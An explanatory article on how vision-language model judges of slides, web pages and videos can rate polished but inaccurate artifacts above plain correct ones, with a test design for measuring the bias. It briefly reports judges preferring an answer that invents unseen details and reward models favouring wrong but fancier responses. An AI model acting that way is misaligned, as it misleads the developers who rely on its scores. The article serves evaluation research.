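# Surface-polish bias in AI judges of slides, web pages and videos

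## What model judges of slides, web pages and videos do

A model judge is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other systems. Judges of slide decks, web pages, posters and videos (*artifacts*, for short) are usually vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video frames as well as text. Developers use model judges because human review of everything a generator produces would cost too much. Surface-polish bias is a judge's tendency to rate an artifact's content more highly because the artifact looks good.

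Suppose two systems each make a ten-slide lesson on the quadratic formula. One deck has a consistent palette, crisp icons and an elegant drawing of a parabola. But its fourth slide gives the formula as x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / a, with the 2 missing from the denominator. A student who applies that to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 gets 4 and 6 instead of 2 and 3. The other deck is black text on white, and its formula is right. A developer gives both decks to a VLM and asks it to score each from 1 to 5.

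The result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. *PPTAgent* (2025) introduced PPTEval, which rates presentations from 1 to 5 on content, design and coherence. Under its content criterion, text should be concise and grammatical, with relevant images. A slide with a 2 missing from the quadratic formula can still meet that criterion. A judge may well mark the slide down anyway, since the correct formula appears many times in any current model's training data, but a judge that followed the written criteria exactly would rank the better-looking deck higher despite the error.

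### From file to image

Before a VLM can look at a deck, software has to turn the file into pictures. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) convert PowerPoint files to PDF for the judge in *PresentBench*, a benchmark of 238 slide-making tasks, and they acknowledge that their method ignores animations and transitions. If a deck reveals a derivation one line at a time, the PDF shows all the lines at once, so the judge cannot see the pacing.

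Some pipelines give the judge no image of the slides. The judge in *SLATE* (2026), a benchmark of language-teaching slides, receives the full HTML source, which includes every character of the text but doesn't show what a learner would see. *ReDeck* (2026) sends its judge one rendered slide at a time. That suits its purpose of counting layout faults, but the judge can't detect contradictions between slides, such as a formula on one slide that conflicts with a worked example on another. *PPTArena* (2025) divides the work between two judges, one that receives only structured data about the slides and one that receives only screenshots.

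Shrinking an image can also make small text unreadable. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for its Claude models, a 3840 × 2160 image shrinks to 2576 × 1449 pixels on Claude 4.7 and later and to 1456 × 819 on older models, which may make text less legible. An exponent 20 pixels tall would shrink to about 13 pixels on the newer models and 8 on the older ones. The newer models process an ordinary 1920 × 1080 slide at full size, so shrinking is less of a worry for single slides than it was.

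A screenshot of a web page mainly leaves out how the page behaves when someone uses it. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 654 pairs of web pages. The VLMs received the user's request, the code of both pages and a screenshot of each page as it first loads. With all of these inputs, GPT-4.1 agreed with expert preferences on 70.3% of pairs. Agreement was 69.6% without the screenshots and 60.6% without the code.

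*WebRISE* (2026) tests generated web pages by operating them in a browser and checking whether each required interaction works. In one shopping cart, unticking the only selected item changed the checkbox but not the total price or the checkout button. Two models with similar visual-quality scores differed widely in how many interactions worked. Pages that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B built from Markdown specifications scored 80.8 for visual quality, and on average 15.5% of their required interactions worked. GPT-5.5's pages, built from the same specifications, scored 83.3, with 64.4% of interactions working. *Avenir-UX* (2026) cites an earlier study of 30 interfaces that found a similar gap, in which judges given static screenshots did moderately well overall but were weak on ease of use.

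### From video to frames

A video judge rarely receives the whole video. By default, Google's Gemini models take one frame per second plus the audio, and Google warns in its documentation that they may miss fast motion and quick scene changes. Several newer Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model selects which segments to inspect and at what frame rate.

Research pipelines can give the judge much less of the video than that. One of the sampling schemes in *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, stops after the first 60 frames, which is two seconds at 30 frames per second. The judge in *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) receives eight frames, none larger than 448 pixels on its longer side. At that size, the 20-pixel exponent from a full-HD lesson would be under 5 pixels tall.

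Zhu and colleagues also measured how skipping frames affects a judge's accuracy. They took videos that matched their prompts and made edited copies that didn't, for example by freezing the actor or reversing the sequence. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, had to accept the original and reject the copy. Given only the middle frame, it did this for none of the ten reversed videos and two of the ten frozen ones. Given eight frames, it succeeded on all ten reversed videos and nine of the frozen ones. It correctly judged left-right swaps at every frame count, because one frame is enough to show them.

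Model judges of videos often receive the narration separately from the pictures, or not at all. *From Content Generation to Learning Support* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PIVOT, a system that generates teaching videos. One model scored individual frames for layout and richness, another scored the narration script for accuracy and logical flow, and human experts judged teaching effectiveness. Neither model received the frames and the script together, so a video in which the narrator reads out the correct formula over a slide showing the wrong one could do well on both scores.

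### The rubric and the source

Along with the images, the judge receives a rubric, a written list of criteria to apply. In *WebVR* (2026), which asks models to recreate web pages from videos, judges given both code and video agreed with people 64.0% of the time without a rubric and 86.7% with one. Li and colleagues found only marginal gains from rubrics when a judge compared two pages directly, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and on how the judge gives its verdict.

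A rubric also narrows what the judge looks for. *WorldJen* gives its judge questions derived from a video's prompt but not the prompt itself, so the judge cannot check any requirement that the questions miss.

Some judges also receive material to check the content against. *PresentBench* supplies the source documents, about 34 pages per task on average, and asks the judge each yes-or-no question about the deck in a separate call. *SLATE* supplies a lesson brief listing the rules that the slides should teach. With material like this, a judge can catch the missing 2 by comparing two formulas. Without it, the judge has only what the model learned in training, which is enough to check the quadratic formula but not a figure from a company's unpublished accounts.

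*Navigating Sparse Evidence* (2026), a paper on answering questions from visual documents, explains why reference answers help. Each of its questions has a short factual answer, such as a year or an institution, so the judge only has to check whether a prediction matches it. Using a different judge model changed the overall score from 77.16 to 76.98. A judge asked how good a lesson is has no such reference answer.

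### Single scores and pairwise comparisons

In single scoring, the judge receives one artifact and returns a number or a set of checklist verdicts. In pairwise comparison, it receives two artifacts made for the same request and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. Single scoring takes fewer judgments, since eight systems need eight scores per task but 28 comparisons if every pair is compared.

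Models are bad at using the scale when they give single scores. An early test, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that several VLMs gave almost everything around 4 out of 5. If both algebra decks get a 4, the developer can't tell which is better. Li and colleagues compared single scores with pairwise comparison on the same web pages, and pairwise comparison raised agreement with experts by more than 8 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 60.9% to 70.3%, compared with 84.6% for human judges.

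Comparison also has problems. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two pages, GPT-4.1 kept the same verdict only about 85% of the time, despite an explicit instruction to ignore order. The advantage of comparison over single scores also does not always hold for larger groups. In *PresentBench*, a model that ranked five decks at once matched human rankings slightly less well than PPTEval's single scores did.

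Side-by-side comparison might not help the plain algebra deck either. Li and colleagues suggest that seeing two candidates together helps a model focus on what distinguishes them. But these two decks differ in design on all ten slides, and the missing 2 is on only one, so the model may focus on the design.

### What counts as polish, and what counts as bias

Surface polish means visual and production quality that can change while the content stays the same, such as colour, layout, imagery and animation. Content accuracy means that what the artifact states, shows or does is correct. A cart total that fails to update is an accuracy fault, even if every word on the page is true.

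Pedagogical substance is whether an artifact is built so that a learner can learn from it. The lesson plans that Ma and colleagues generate illustrate what this involves: a stated objective, a reminder of what the learner already needs to know, step-by-step explanation, planned visuals, worked examples, and questions that expose misunderstandings. A deck can be completely accurate and have almost none of these, as when it consists of a single slide showing only the correct quadratic formula.

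These categories overlap, and no definition will fully separate them. Legible type is a design choice, but students can't learn from an exponent they can't read. A parabola that crosses the axis at 2 and 3 makes a slide prettier and also shows what a root is. Published criteria mix them too. The "pedagogical verification" that Ma and colleagues apply includes checks for overlapping elements and poor spacing. A slide checklist in *Presenting a Paper is an Art* (2025) puts spelling mistakes under professionalism and uses a single question to cover whether the information is "clear, accurate, and relevant". The handsome algebra deck is clear and relevant but inaccurate, so a single answer can't describe it.

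A workable test for whether a feature is polish is to change it and ask whether a learner would lose anything. A learner usually loses nothing when the colour scheme is swapped for another readable one, so the colours were polish. Shrinking the type until the exponents blur does remove something the learner needs. Some features are harder to classify, such as a colour that links a term in an equation to its curve on a graph.

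Polish bias is a change, caused by polish alone, in a judge's rating of content or in a ranking meant to reflect content. Giving a well-designed artifact a high mark for design is not bias. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores interface designs on 22 criteria such as alignment, spacing and typography, and its purpose is to reward good design. *PresentBench* scores design and content separately. Among the eight slide generators it tested, the commercial product Gamma came second from bottom on visual design, with 22.6 out of 100, but top on fidelity, which measures whether each slide sticks to what the source supports, with 54.1.

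If the algebra deck's color palette raised its mark for correctness, that would be bias, which psychologists call the halo effect. A heavily weighted design criterion is a slightly different problem. The judge may apply every criterion faithfully, and the better-looking deck still gets the higher total because its design points make up for the points it lost on accuracy. That's fine if the developer wants a combined score for design and content, but it also counts as polish bias if the developer uses the total to rank lessons by correctness.

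### Where the scores go, and how researchers check them

Model judges are used most visibly in benchmarks. *Paper2Web* (2025) has a model rate web pages made from research papers for interactivity, aesthetics and informativeness. A developer can also generate several drafts and keep the highest-scoring one, or send the judge's criticisms back to the system that made the artifact. PIVOT similarly has a model repair the code that draws a video when its automatic checks find a fault in layout, facts or explanation. Judge scores can also serve as training rewards, and then any bias in the judge affects the model being trained.

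To find out whether a judge deserves trust, researchers mostly compare its verdicts with people's. Three statistics come up repeatedly.

Rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse. Using Kendall's version of the measure, Huang and colleagues report 0.764 between their judges' ranking of eleven models and professional designers' ranking, so the two rankings put close to nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. On Spearman's version, *PresentBench* reached 0.532 with human rankings of slide decks, and PPTEval reached 0.303. People agreed with one another at 0.664, so the highest correlation a judge of slides can reach is well below 1.

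The agreement rate is the share of individual verdicts on which the judge and the human agree. In *FigmaEval*, it was 76.58% of design pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that an agreement rate means little without a baseline. When their judge saw eight frames per video, it agreed with people on 92.7% of videos, but most of the videos were fine, so accepting every video would have scored 88.6%. With only one frame, the same judge still agreed with people on 91.1% of videos but failed on every reversed video.

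In one set of ten edited pairs, where a moving object misses the target it should hit, GPT-6.1 Sol got seven pairs right and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got four. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, is wide for such a small test. It runs from about 35% to 93% for seven out of ten and from about 12% to 74% for four out of ten, so ten pairs are too few to show which model is the better judge.

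## How polish can outrank accuracy, and how to test for it

A polished lesson with a wrong formula can outscore a plain, correct one for at least four reasons. Most of the rubric's points may go to appearance. The judge may detect good design more reliably than it detects errors. Good design may also raise the judge's rating of accuracy. And a developer who generates many drafts and keeps the top scorer will select for whatever the judge detects best.

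### Rubrics that mostly score appearance

Chen, Lin and Shou (2025), in *Code2Video*, built a system that writes animation code for teaching videos, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the results. Their judging prompt has five dimensions worth 20 points each: element layout, attractiveness, logic flow, accuracy and depth, and visual consistency. Layout, attractiveness and visual consistency, which all concern how the video looks, account for 60 of the 100 points. Factual correctness is one of seven bullet points under accuracy and depth, alongside others such as coverage, clarity and use of examples. The prompt gives no weights for these bullets, but if a judge weighted them equally, factual correctness would be worth just under 3 points out of 100.

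The weight given to each dimension can decide the ranking. Three models wrote animation code directly, without the paper's planning and checking steps. On accuracy and depth, with scores rescaled to 100, GPT-5's videos scored 26.0, GPT-4.1's scored 24.8 and Claude Opus 4.1's scored 18.4. The five-dimension average reversed the order, with Claude at 37.8, GPT-4.1 at 34.2 and GPT-5 at 32.7. That doesn't prove the average put the wrong model first, since Claude's videos also scored slightly higher on the paper's separate quiz measure. Chen and colleagues also label the average "Aesthetics", which is a fair name.

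Some rubrics have no real accuracy criterion. The reward prompt in *WebGen-R1* (2026), a system for training website generators, tells the judge to evaluate a page's "functional design" and then grade its "appearance" from 0 to 5. *See Before You Code* (2026) had people rate educational animations on seven dimensions. Its content item runs from "severely off-topic" to "fully on-topic", so an animation that derives the wrong quadratic formula could still be rated fully on-topic. The paper warns against treating this item as a check on factual correctness.

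A developer could learn weights from human judgments instead of giving every dimension 20 points by default. *Measuring What Matters Beyond Text* (2026) did this for summaries that combine text and images. Factual grounding received the most weight, followed by the structure and coverage of the text, then visual refinements. Summaries are mostly text, so those weights may not suit slides, but the same method could be used to fit weights for slides.

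### Design is easier to see than errors

A judge can assess a deck's palette from almost any slide. To penalize the missing 2 in the quadratic formula, it has to read one small expression correctly, compare it with the right one, and treat the difference as serious. Errors that only show up across several slides are probably even harder to catch, since *VLM-SlideEval* (2025) found VLMs competent at extracting content from single slides but unreliable on the narrative of a whole deck.

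Human reviewers have the same problem. *Bespoke* (2026), a paper on generated lecture videos, asked reviewers who already knew the topic to score accuracy while watching, without the seed material behind the lecture. The paper notes that the score therefore records the errors they noticed. Everyone who sees an ugly slide will mark it down, but an error that every reviewer misses doesn't lower the score.

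A judge may also prefer a wrong answer even when it can detect the error. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), VLMs chose between two answers to a question about an image. One question was about the name of a park, but the image didn't show the name. One answer correctly declined to name the park, and the other gave an invented name and claimed it was on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, but when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the image didn't show a name.

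The same pattern appeared on one benchmark, where judges were about 40 to 60 percentage points less accurate when the more informative answer was wrong than when it was right. Removing the image only lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human preferences from 66.5% to 65.5%. The models tested are well behind current ones, and an informative answer isn't the same as a polished slide. Still, whether a model can find an error and whether the error affects its score are separate questions, so a developer needs to test both.

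### Halo from design onto accuracy

If a judge gives better-looking decks higher accuracy ratings, that might be a halo effect, or those decks might be more accurate. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) notes that ratings of a person's different traits tend to correlate, but that people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. Similarly, an author who takes care over design may also take care over facts. Only an experiment can separate the two explanations.

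In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, 118 students watched a seven-minute interview with a psychology instructor who had a Belgian accent. Half saw him act warm and the rest saw him act cold. The warm version raised average liking from 3.18 to 5.48 on an 8-point scale, as intended, but students who saw it also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as more appealing. He might simply have smiled more in the warm version, so the researchers showed both tapes without sound to another 34 students. Those students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so the difference had come from what he said. When asked whether liking him had influenced their other ratings, most students in the main experiment said it had not. A model judge's explanation of its score may be no more reliable than those students' answers.

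The best measurement of halo in model judges comes from essay scoring. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), a pre-registered audit, had twelve models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each competency's difficulty. The leftover parts of a judge's five scores should then be roughly unrelated, and any remaining correlation between them is called residual halo.

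The mean residual halo was .264. It ranged from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Trained human raters of two sets of English essays showed halo values of .00 to .07 on one set and .26 on the other. The models therefore showed clearly more halo than the low-halo raters, but not clearly more than the high-halo ones. However, the models and the people had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the people. The models' median was .19 on the first set, against .36 and .47 for the two human raters, and .37 on the second, against .53 and .59. No model exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set.

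The human figures for the same raters also rose from .00–.26 in one analysis to .36–.59 in the other. The statistic depends too much on how it is calculated to show whether models or people have more halo, and Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved. But scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved the models' residual halo, which is some evidence that part of it comes from judging all the competencies at once.

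The audit used essays, which have no visual design, so it can't show that visual polish raises accuracy ratings. It does suggest that a model's scores on different criteria aren't independent, although Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, list independence among the defining properties of a rubric. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) likewise reports that judges tend to give similar scores across dimensions even when some are objectively weaker. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion for the same response changes with the other criteria being scored.

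Visual halo could also come from human preference data. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people comparing AI-generated images ranked those with more attractive faces higher, and that models trained to predict human preferences shared the bias.

### A simple scoring model

A small model makes it easier to see how the rubric's weights, the difficulty of seeing errors, and halo combine. Let A be an artifact's true accuracy and P its true polish, both on a 1-to-5 scale. Suppose the judge produces two ratings and a total:

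- accuracy rating = constant + aA + hP
- polish rating = constant + bP
- total = w × accuracy rating + v × polish rating

Here *a* is how strongly the accuracy rating responds to real accuracy, *b* is how strongly the polish rating responds to real polish, and *h* is the halo. The rubric's author chooses the weights *w* and *v*. A perfect judge would have a = b = 1 and h = 0.

One extra point of polish adds vb to the total through the polish rating and wh through the accuracy rating. One extra point of accuracy adds wa. The exchange rate, meaning how many points of accuracy one point of polish can offset, is therefore

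(vb + wh) / (wa).

With the invented values w = v = 0.5, a = 0.3, b = 0.8 and h = 0.2, the exchange rate is (0.4 + 0.1) / 0.15, or about 3.3. The rubric's author wanted accuracy and polish to count equally, but in practice a point of polish counts for more than three points of accuracy.

Now suppose the plain algebra deck has accuracy 5 and polish 2, and the handsome one has accuracy 2 and polish 4. With equal weights and a perfect judge, the plain deck should win by 3.5 to 3.0. With the invented judge, its three-point lead in accuracy is worth 3 × 0.15 = 0.45, and its two-point deficit in polish costs 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. It loses by 0.55. (The constants are the same for both decks, so they cancel.)

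The formula can also be written as

(v/w) × (b/a) + h/a,

which separates the causes. The rubric's weights give v/w, the relative visibility of design and errors gives b/a, and halo adds h/a. In the invented example, that's 1 × 2.67 + 0.67. Most of the problem comes from the judge's weak response to errors. Without any halo, the exchange rate would still be 2.67 and the plain deck would still lose, by 0.35.

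The plain deck leads by three points of accuracy and trails by two points of polish, so it wins whenever the exchange rate is below 1.5. The developer could lower the rate enough by raising *a* from 0.3 to a bit over 0.67, for instance by giving the judge a reference to check the formulas against. Changing only the weights would mean putting more than 76% of the total on accuracy.

Under a rubric like the one in *Code2Video*, even a perfect judge would have an exchange rate of 3 if polish moves the three visual dimensions together.

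Real judges' scores won't be exactly linear. Ratings stop at 5, and a sensible judge might cap the total of any lesson with a serious error, so that no amount of polish could make up for it. The formula is best taken as a summary of how a judge behaves over the range of artifacts in a test.

### Picking the best of many drafts

Choosing among drafts makes the exchange rate matter more. Suppose a developer generates ten versions of the algebra lesson and keeps the one with the highest total. Assume that accuracy and polish vary independently between drafts, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and that the judge has the invented values above and no random noise. The highest of ten totals is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft is about 1.47 points more polished and 0.44 points more accurate than the average draft. Choosing on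 accuracy alone would have raised accuracy by 1.54 points.

Selection still improves accuracy here, but much less than it could. It would lower accuracy only if more polished drafts tended to be less accurate, and with these numbers the correlation between polish and accuracy would have to be below −0.3. At −0.5, the winner would be about 0.35 points less accurate than the average draft. Whether a given generator produces drafts like that is an empirical question.

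Random noise also tends to inflate the highest-scoring candidate's score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much that score overstates the candidate's real gain. On a fresh test set, the overstatement is (1 − r) × σ × κ, where r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and κ is the 1.54 from above when there are ten candidates. If half the variation is real and σ is 0.5 points, the winner among ten candidates looks almost 0.4 points better than it is.

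Unlike that kind of noise, polish bias favours a particular kind of draft. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) says that when candidates carry different biases, "the winner is also selected on bias". It also cites earlier work on choosing the best of n candidates, in which the judge's score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

A judge that agrees well with people overall can still let polish outrank accuracy. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that selection depends on telling apart drafts made for the *same* prompt. A judge's scores can correlate fairly well across a whole dataset because they separate easy prompts from hard ones, even if it gives four drafts of one answer the same score. In the paper's example, the best of four drafts has a quality of 0.90, and a judge that ties them all gets 0.74 on average. Ten drafts of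 one algebra lesson may have nearly identical facts and differ mainly in design, in which case design will decide the winner, which does no harm if all ten are right.

Tests on pairs can also overstate how accurate a judge will be in use. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate when picking a verified reference from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than when comparing it with one alternative at a time.

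### The four-version test

One way to look for polish bias is to collect existing artifacts and sort them. Zou and colleagues did something like this when they divided answer pairs by whether the more informative answer was the right one. But the sorted groups may differ in other ways. For example, the questions where the more informative answer was wrong may have been harder.

Building the versions is cleaner. The tester starts with a correct, plain deck and makes a polished copy by applying a professional theme with better colours and spacing. Deleting the 2 from the formula in a copy of each deck gives four versions of one lesson, in which the error and the polish vary separately. The tester repeats this for several dozen lessons and has the judge score each version in a separate call.

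*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a larger version of this design to test reward models, which score a language model's text responses during training. Each prompt had a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48 and gave nearly the same score, 4.47, to a version with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which made it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66.

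Liu and colleagues' "hard accuracy" measures accuracy on crossed pairs, in which the wrong response has the fancier style. A leading reward model of the time scored 46.6% on these, below the 50% expected from guessing. Those models are now two years old, but the benchmark is still in use. In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* used its easy and hard splits to study how to remove such biases.

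Here are invented average scores for a four-version test of slide decks, with equal weights on the two ratings:

| Version | Accuracy rating | Design rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 4.3 | 2.6 | 3.45 |
| Correct, polished | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.35 |
| Wrong, plain | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.90 |
| Wrong, polished | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.00 |

**Effect of polish on the accuracy rating.** Polish adds 0.2 to the correct deck's rating and 0.6 to the wrong one's, an average of 0.4. This difference measures halo directly, because the plain and polished versions contain the same facts and an unbiased judge would rate their accuracy about the same.

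The missing 2 lowers the score by 1.1 points in the plain deck and 0.7 in the polished one, an average of 0.9. If this average were near zero, the judge would not be detecting the error, and there would be little point in discussing how polish affects its treatment of errors.

**Interaction.** The error lowers the accuracy rating by 0.4 points less when the deck is polished. This suggests that polish makes the judge worse at telling correct decks from wrong ones, because if it only made the judge more lenient, both accuracy ratings would have risen equally. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses signal detection theory to draw the same distinction for judges that see a persuasive explanation alongside an answer. The rating scale could also explain the result, since the correct deck already had 4.3 out of 5 and so had less room to rise than the wrong deck.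 Repeating the test on a 100-point scale, or with decks that score lower to begin with, would help rule this out.

The **crossed-pair reversal rate** is the share of lessons for which the polished, wrong deck scores above the plain, correct one. In the table, the plain deck is ahead by 0.5 on the accuracy rating and behind by 0.55 on the total, but averages can hide many individual failures. Suppose that, on the accuracy rating alone, the wrong deck scores higher in 12 of 40 lessons, or 30%. Some of those reversals might have happened without any polish, so the test also needs a baseline comparison between two plain decks for each lesson, one correct and one wrong. If the wrong deck wins only 4 of those 40 comparisons, polish accounts for most of the reversals. Ties should be counted separately.

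With 40 lessons, the 95% confidence interval around that 30% runs from about 17% to 47%. That's enough to show a serious problem, but the interval is too wide to rank two judges with similar rates.

The same table gives the values for the scoring model. Suppose experts agree that the error lowers true accuracy from 5 to 2 and that the theme raises true polish from 2 to 4. Then *a* is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3, *h* is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 and *b* is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. These are the numbers used earlier, and they give an exchange rate of 3.3. That rate depends on the expert ratings. If experts thought the missing 2 lowered accuracy by only one point, *a* would be 0.9 and the exchange rate would be about 1.1.

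It's also important to report the crossed pairs separately. In the benchmark that Zou and colleagues examined, the more informative answer was the wrong one in only 32% of pairs, and judges scored above 65% overall. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the same judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

### Checks before trusting the result

The plain and polished versions must have the same content. Software can compare their text and numbers, but people should check the images, since a redesign may add an informative diagram or drop a label. Changing the style can easily change the content too. In RM-Bench, a language model made the concise responses by summarising the detailed ones, so they also left out information. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals, and three students rated each edit on whether it preserved all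 the factual claims.

Whoever builds the test also has to confirm that each error appears in the wrong version and not in the correct one. Human annotators did this for RM-Bench's chat questions, and the filtering removed most of the 519 starting prompts. The error must still be visible in what the judge receives after any conversion, shrinking or frame sampling. A simple check is to ask the judge about it in a separate call, for example what the denominator on slide four is. If the judge can't answer, the problem is perception. If it answers correctly but still gives the slide full marks for accuracy, the problem is in how it scores what it sees.

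Both versions should be equally legible, with the same type size and similar contrast, since legibility isn't just polish.

An edit meant to change one quality can also change others, and these side effects may depend on whether the edit makes the work better or worse. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) edited answers to 105 health questions to pass or fail one rubric, then scored them on another. Making answers worse on the first rubric lowered their scores on the second, but making them better didn't reliably raise those scores. For slides, it would be sensible to make some of the wrong decks by breaking correct ones, and some of the correct decks by repairing wrong ones.

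If the judge compares decks side by side, it should see each pair in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with pairs of text responses that had identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Order had a tiny effect, at most 0.04, while four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, with bias scores from 0.40 to 0.76. The study also had two people compare 30 of the pairs, in case Markdown really was easier to read. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. A human baseline like this would be useful for slides too.

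Finally, the test needs repeated runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most common score for that response. With a single run, a tester could easily mistake that variation for an effect of polish. Averaging several runs reduces the noise but doesn't remove any bias. In Sunkavalli's audit, repeating the calls made the models' essay scores more stable but not accurate.

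## How production quality sways human raters

Developers use human ratings to train and check model judges. If people rate good-looking lessons as more accurate, a judge with the same bias will match their ratings better than an unbiased judge would, and the developer will take that as a sign that the judge works. Most of the evidence on this bias in people comes from studies of cash machines, web shops, recorded talks and lectures, so it applies only indirectly to AI-made slides.

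### Beauty and ease of use

In the best-known experiment on interfaces, *What is beautiful is usable* (Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar, 2000), 132 engineering students rated nine screen layouts for a cash machine from 1 to 10 for beauty, ease of use and amount of information. The layouts all contained the same objects in different arrangements. Each student then did eleven tasks, such as withdrawing cash, on a layout they had rated high, medium or low for beauty. For about half of the students, the researchers made the machine harder to use by adding an average delay of nine seconds per task and making some buttons fail to respond to the first press.

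Ratings of beauty and ease of use correlated at 0.66 before the students used the machine and at 0.71 afterwards. The sabotage raised the average time per task from 23.5 to 37.5 seconds but had no significant effect on how usable the students said the machine was, whereas the beauty of the layout did. Converted into shares of variance, the paper's test statistics show that beauty accounts for about 7.5% of the variation in usability ratings that the other factors leave unexplained, and the sabotage for about 1%. Beauty had little to do with the students' ratings of the amount of information, so they weren't simply giving high marks to everything about a layout they liked.

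This looks like a strong halo effect, but students with beautiful layouts had expected them to be easy to use. Each student had already rated the beauty of the layout they worked on. Before using the machine, students with beautiful layouts rated their usability at about 7.3 on average, compared with about 3.6 for students with ugly layouts. Tractinsky and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, which is less convincing than assigning layouts at random. But students were no faster on the beautiful layouts, so those layouts don't seem to have been really better.

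Later studies had conflicting results. *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty* (Hassenzahl and Monk, 2010) reviewed 25 correlations between beauty and perceived usability and found that they varied widely. In *Is beautiful really usable?* (Tuch, Roth and colleagues, 2012), 80 people each used one of four versions of an online shop, with looks and usability varied separately. Looks didn't affect perceived usability, but people who had used a hard-to-use version rated it as less attractive.

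Grishin and Gillan (2019), in *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, used the same design with a website for medical patients. They randomly assigned people to one of four versions and asked them to do three tasks a day, such as finding a blood glucose result, for four days. Among the 117 people with complete data, looks accounted for 0.6% of the variation in usability ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero, and real usability accounted for 9.1%. This is nearly the reverse of the cash-machine result on the same measure.

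But even in this study, people who found the site prettier tended to rate it as more usable. Within each version, the first-day correlation between the usability questionnaire and one of the beauty questionnaires was between 0.26 and 0.55. So beauty and usability ratings can be correlated even when changing a site's looks has no detectable effect on its usability ratings. Likewise, when a model judge's scores on different criteria move together, as they did in Sunkavalli's essay audit, that doesn't by itself show that one criterion influences the score on another.

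Other experiments did find an effect. In *Smartphone app aesthetics influence users' experience and performance*, Perrig, Ueffing and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 281 people to a good-looking or an ugly version of the same web app, and those with the good-looking version rated it significantly more usable. Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) list several earlier experiments that changed only a product's appearance, such as the colours of a web page or the shape of a simulated electronic phonebook, all of which found that better looks raised usability ratings.

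Looks probably raise usability ratings for some products and some users, but it isn't clear which. The data don't support the idea that looks matter only until people have some experience of the product. Tuch and colleagues found no effect of looks even before people used the shop, and Grishin and Gillan found none on any of the four days.

Researchers who study AI-made web pages often ask raters about something close to appearance. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) collected 4,075 votes from 194 designers, developers and researchers, who compared pairs of AI-made sites and answered "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" The benchmark is meant to measure visual craft, so a vote for the prettier site is correct rather than biased. That preference would become a problem if a developer used the votes to train a judge of overall quality. Jung and colleagues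 also note that expert taste correlates only moderately with what ordinary users find appealing, so the choice of raters affects which kind of polish a judge learns to reward.

### Sound quality and credibility

Recorded talks are closer to teaching videos. For *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz (2018) made versions of recordings of scientists with good and poor sound. According to USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018), 97 people watched two short clips of conference talks, one in physics and one in engineering, with good sound on one and poor sound on the other. Poor sound lowered their ratings of the talk, the speaker's intelligence and likeability, and the importance of the research. It had similar effects on another 99 people's ratings of radio interviews with a geneticist and a physicist.

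Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021), in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, measured such effects in three experiments with 593 people in total. In the first, 195 people heard two children describe everyday events, one in clear audio and one with an added echo. They rated the child with the echo 0.32 standard deviations less credible, reliable and trustworthy. With adult witnesses, the difference was 0.55 standard deviations. Poor audio also led people to give the evidence less weight when judging a defendant's guilt.

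Poor sound affects comprehension as well as polish. Listeners rated the echoing child as much harder to understand, at 2.0 out of 5 compared with 4.1, and in the second experiment people who heard poor audio remembered fewer of the facts. A listener who misses part of the evidence has some reason to rely on it less. Bild and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that the effect on guilt judgments remained when they held memory for the key facts constant.

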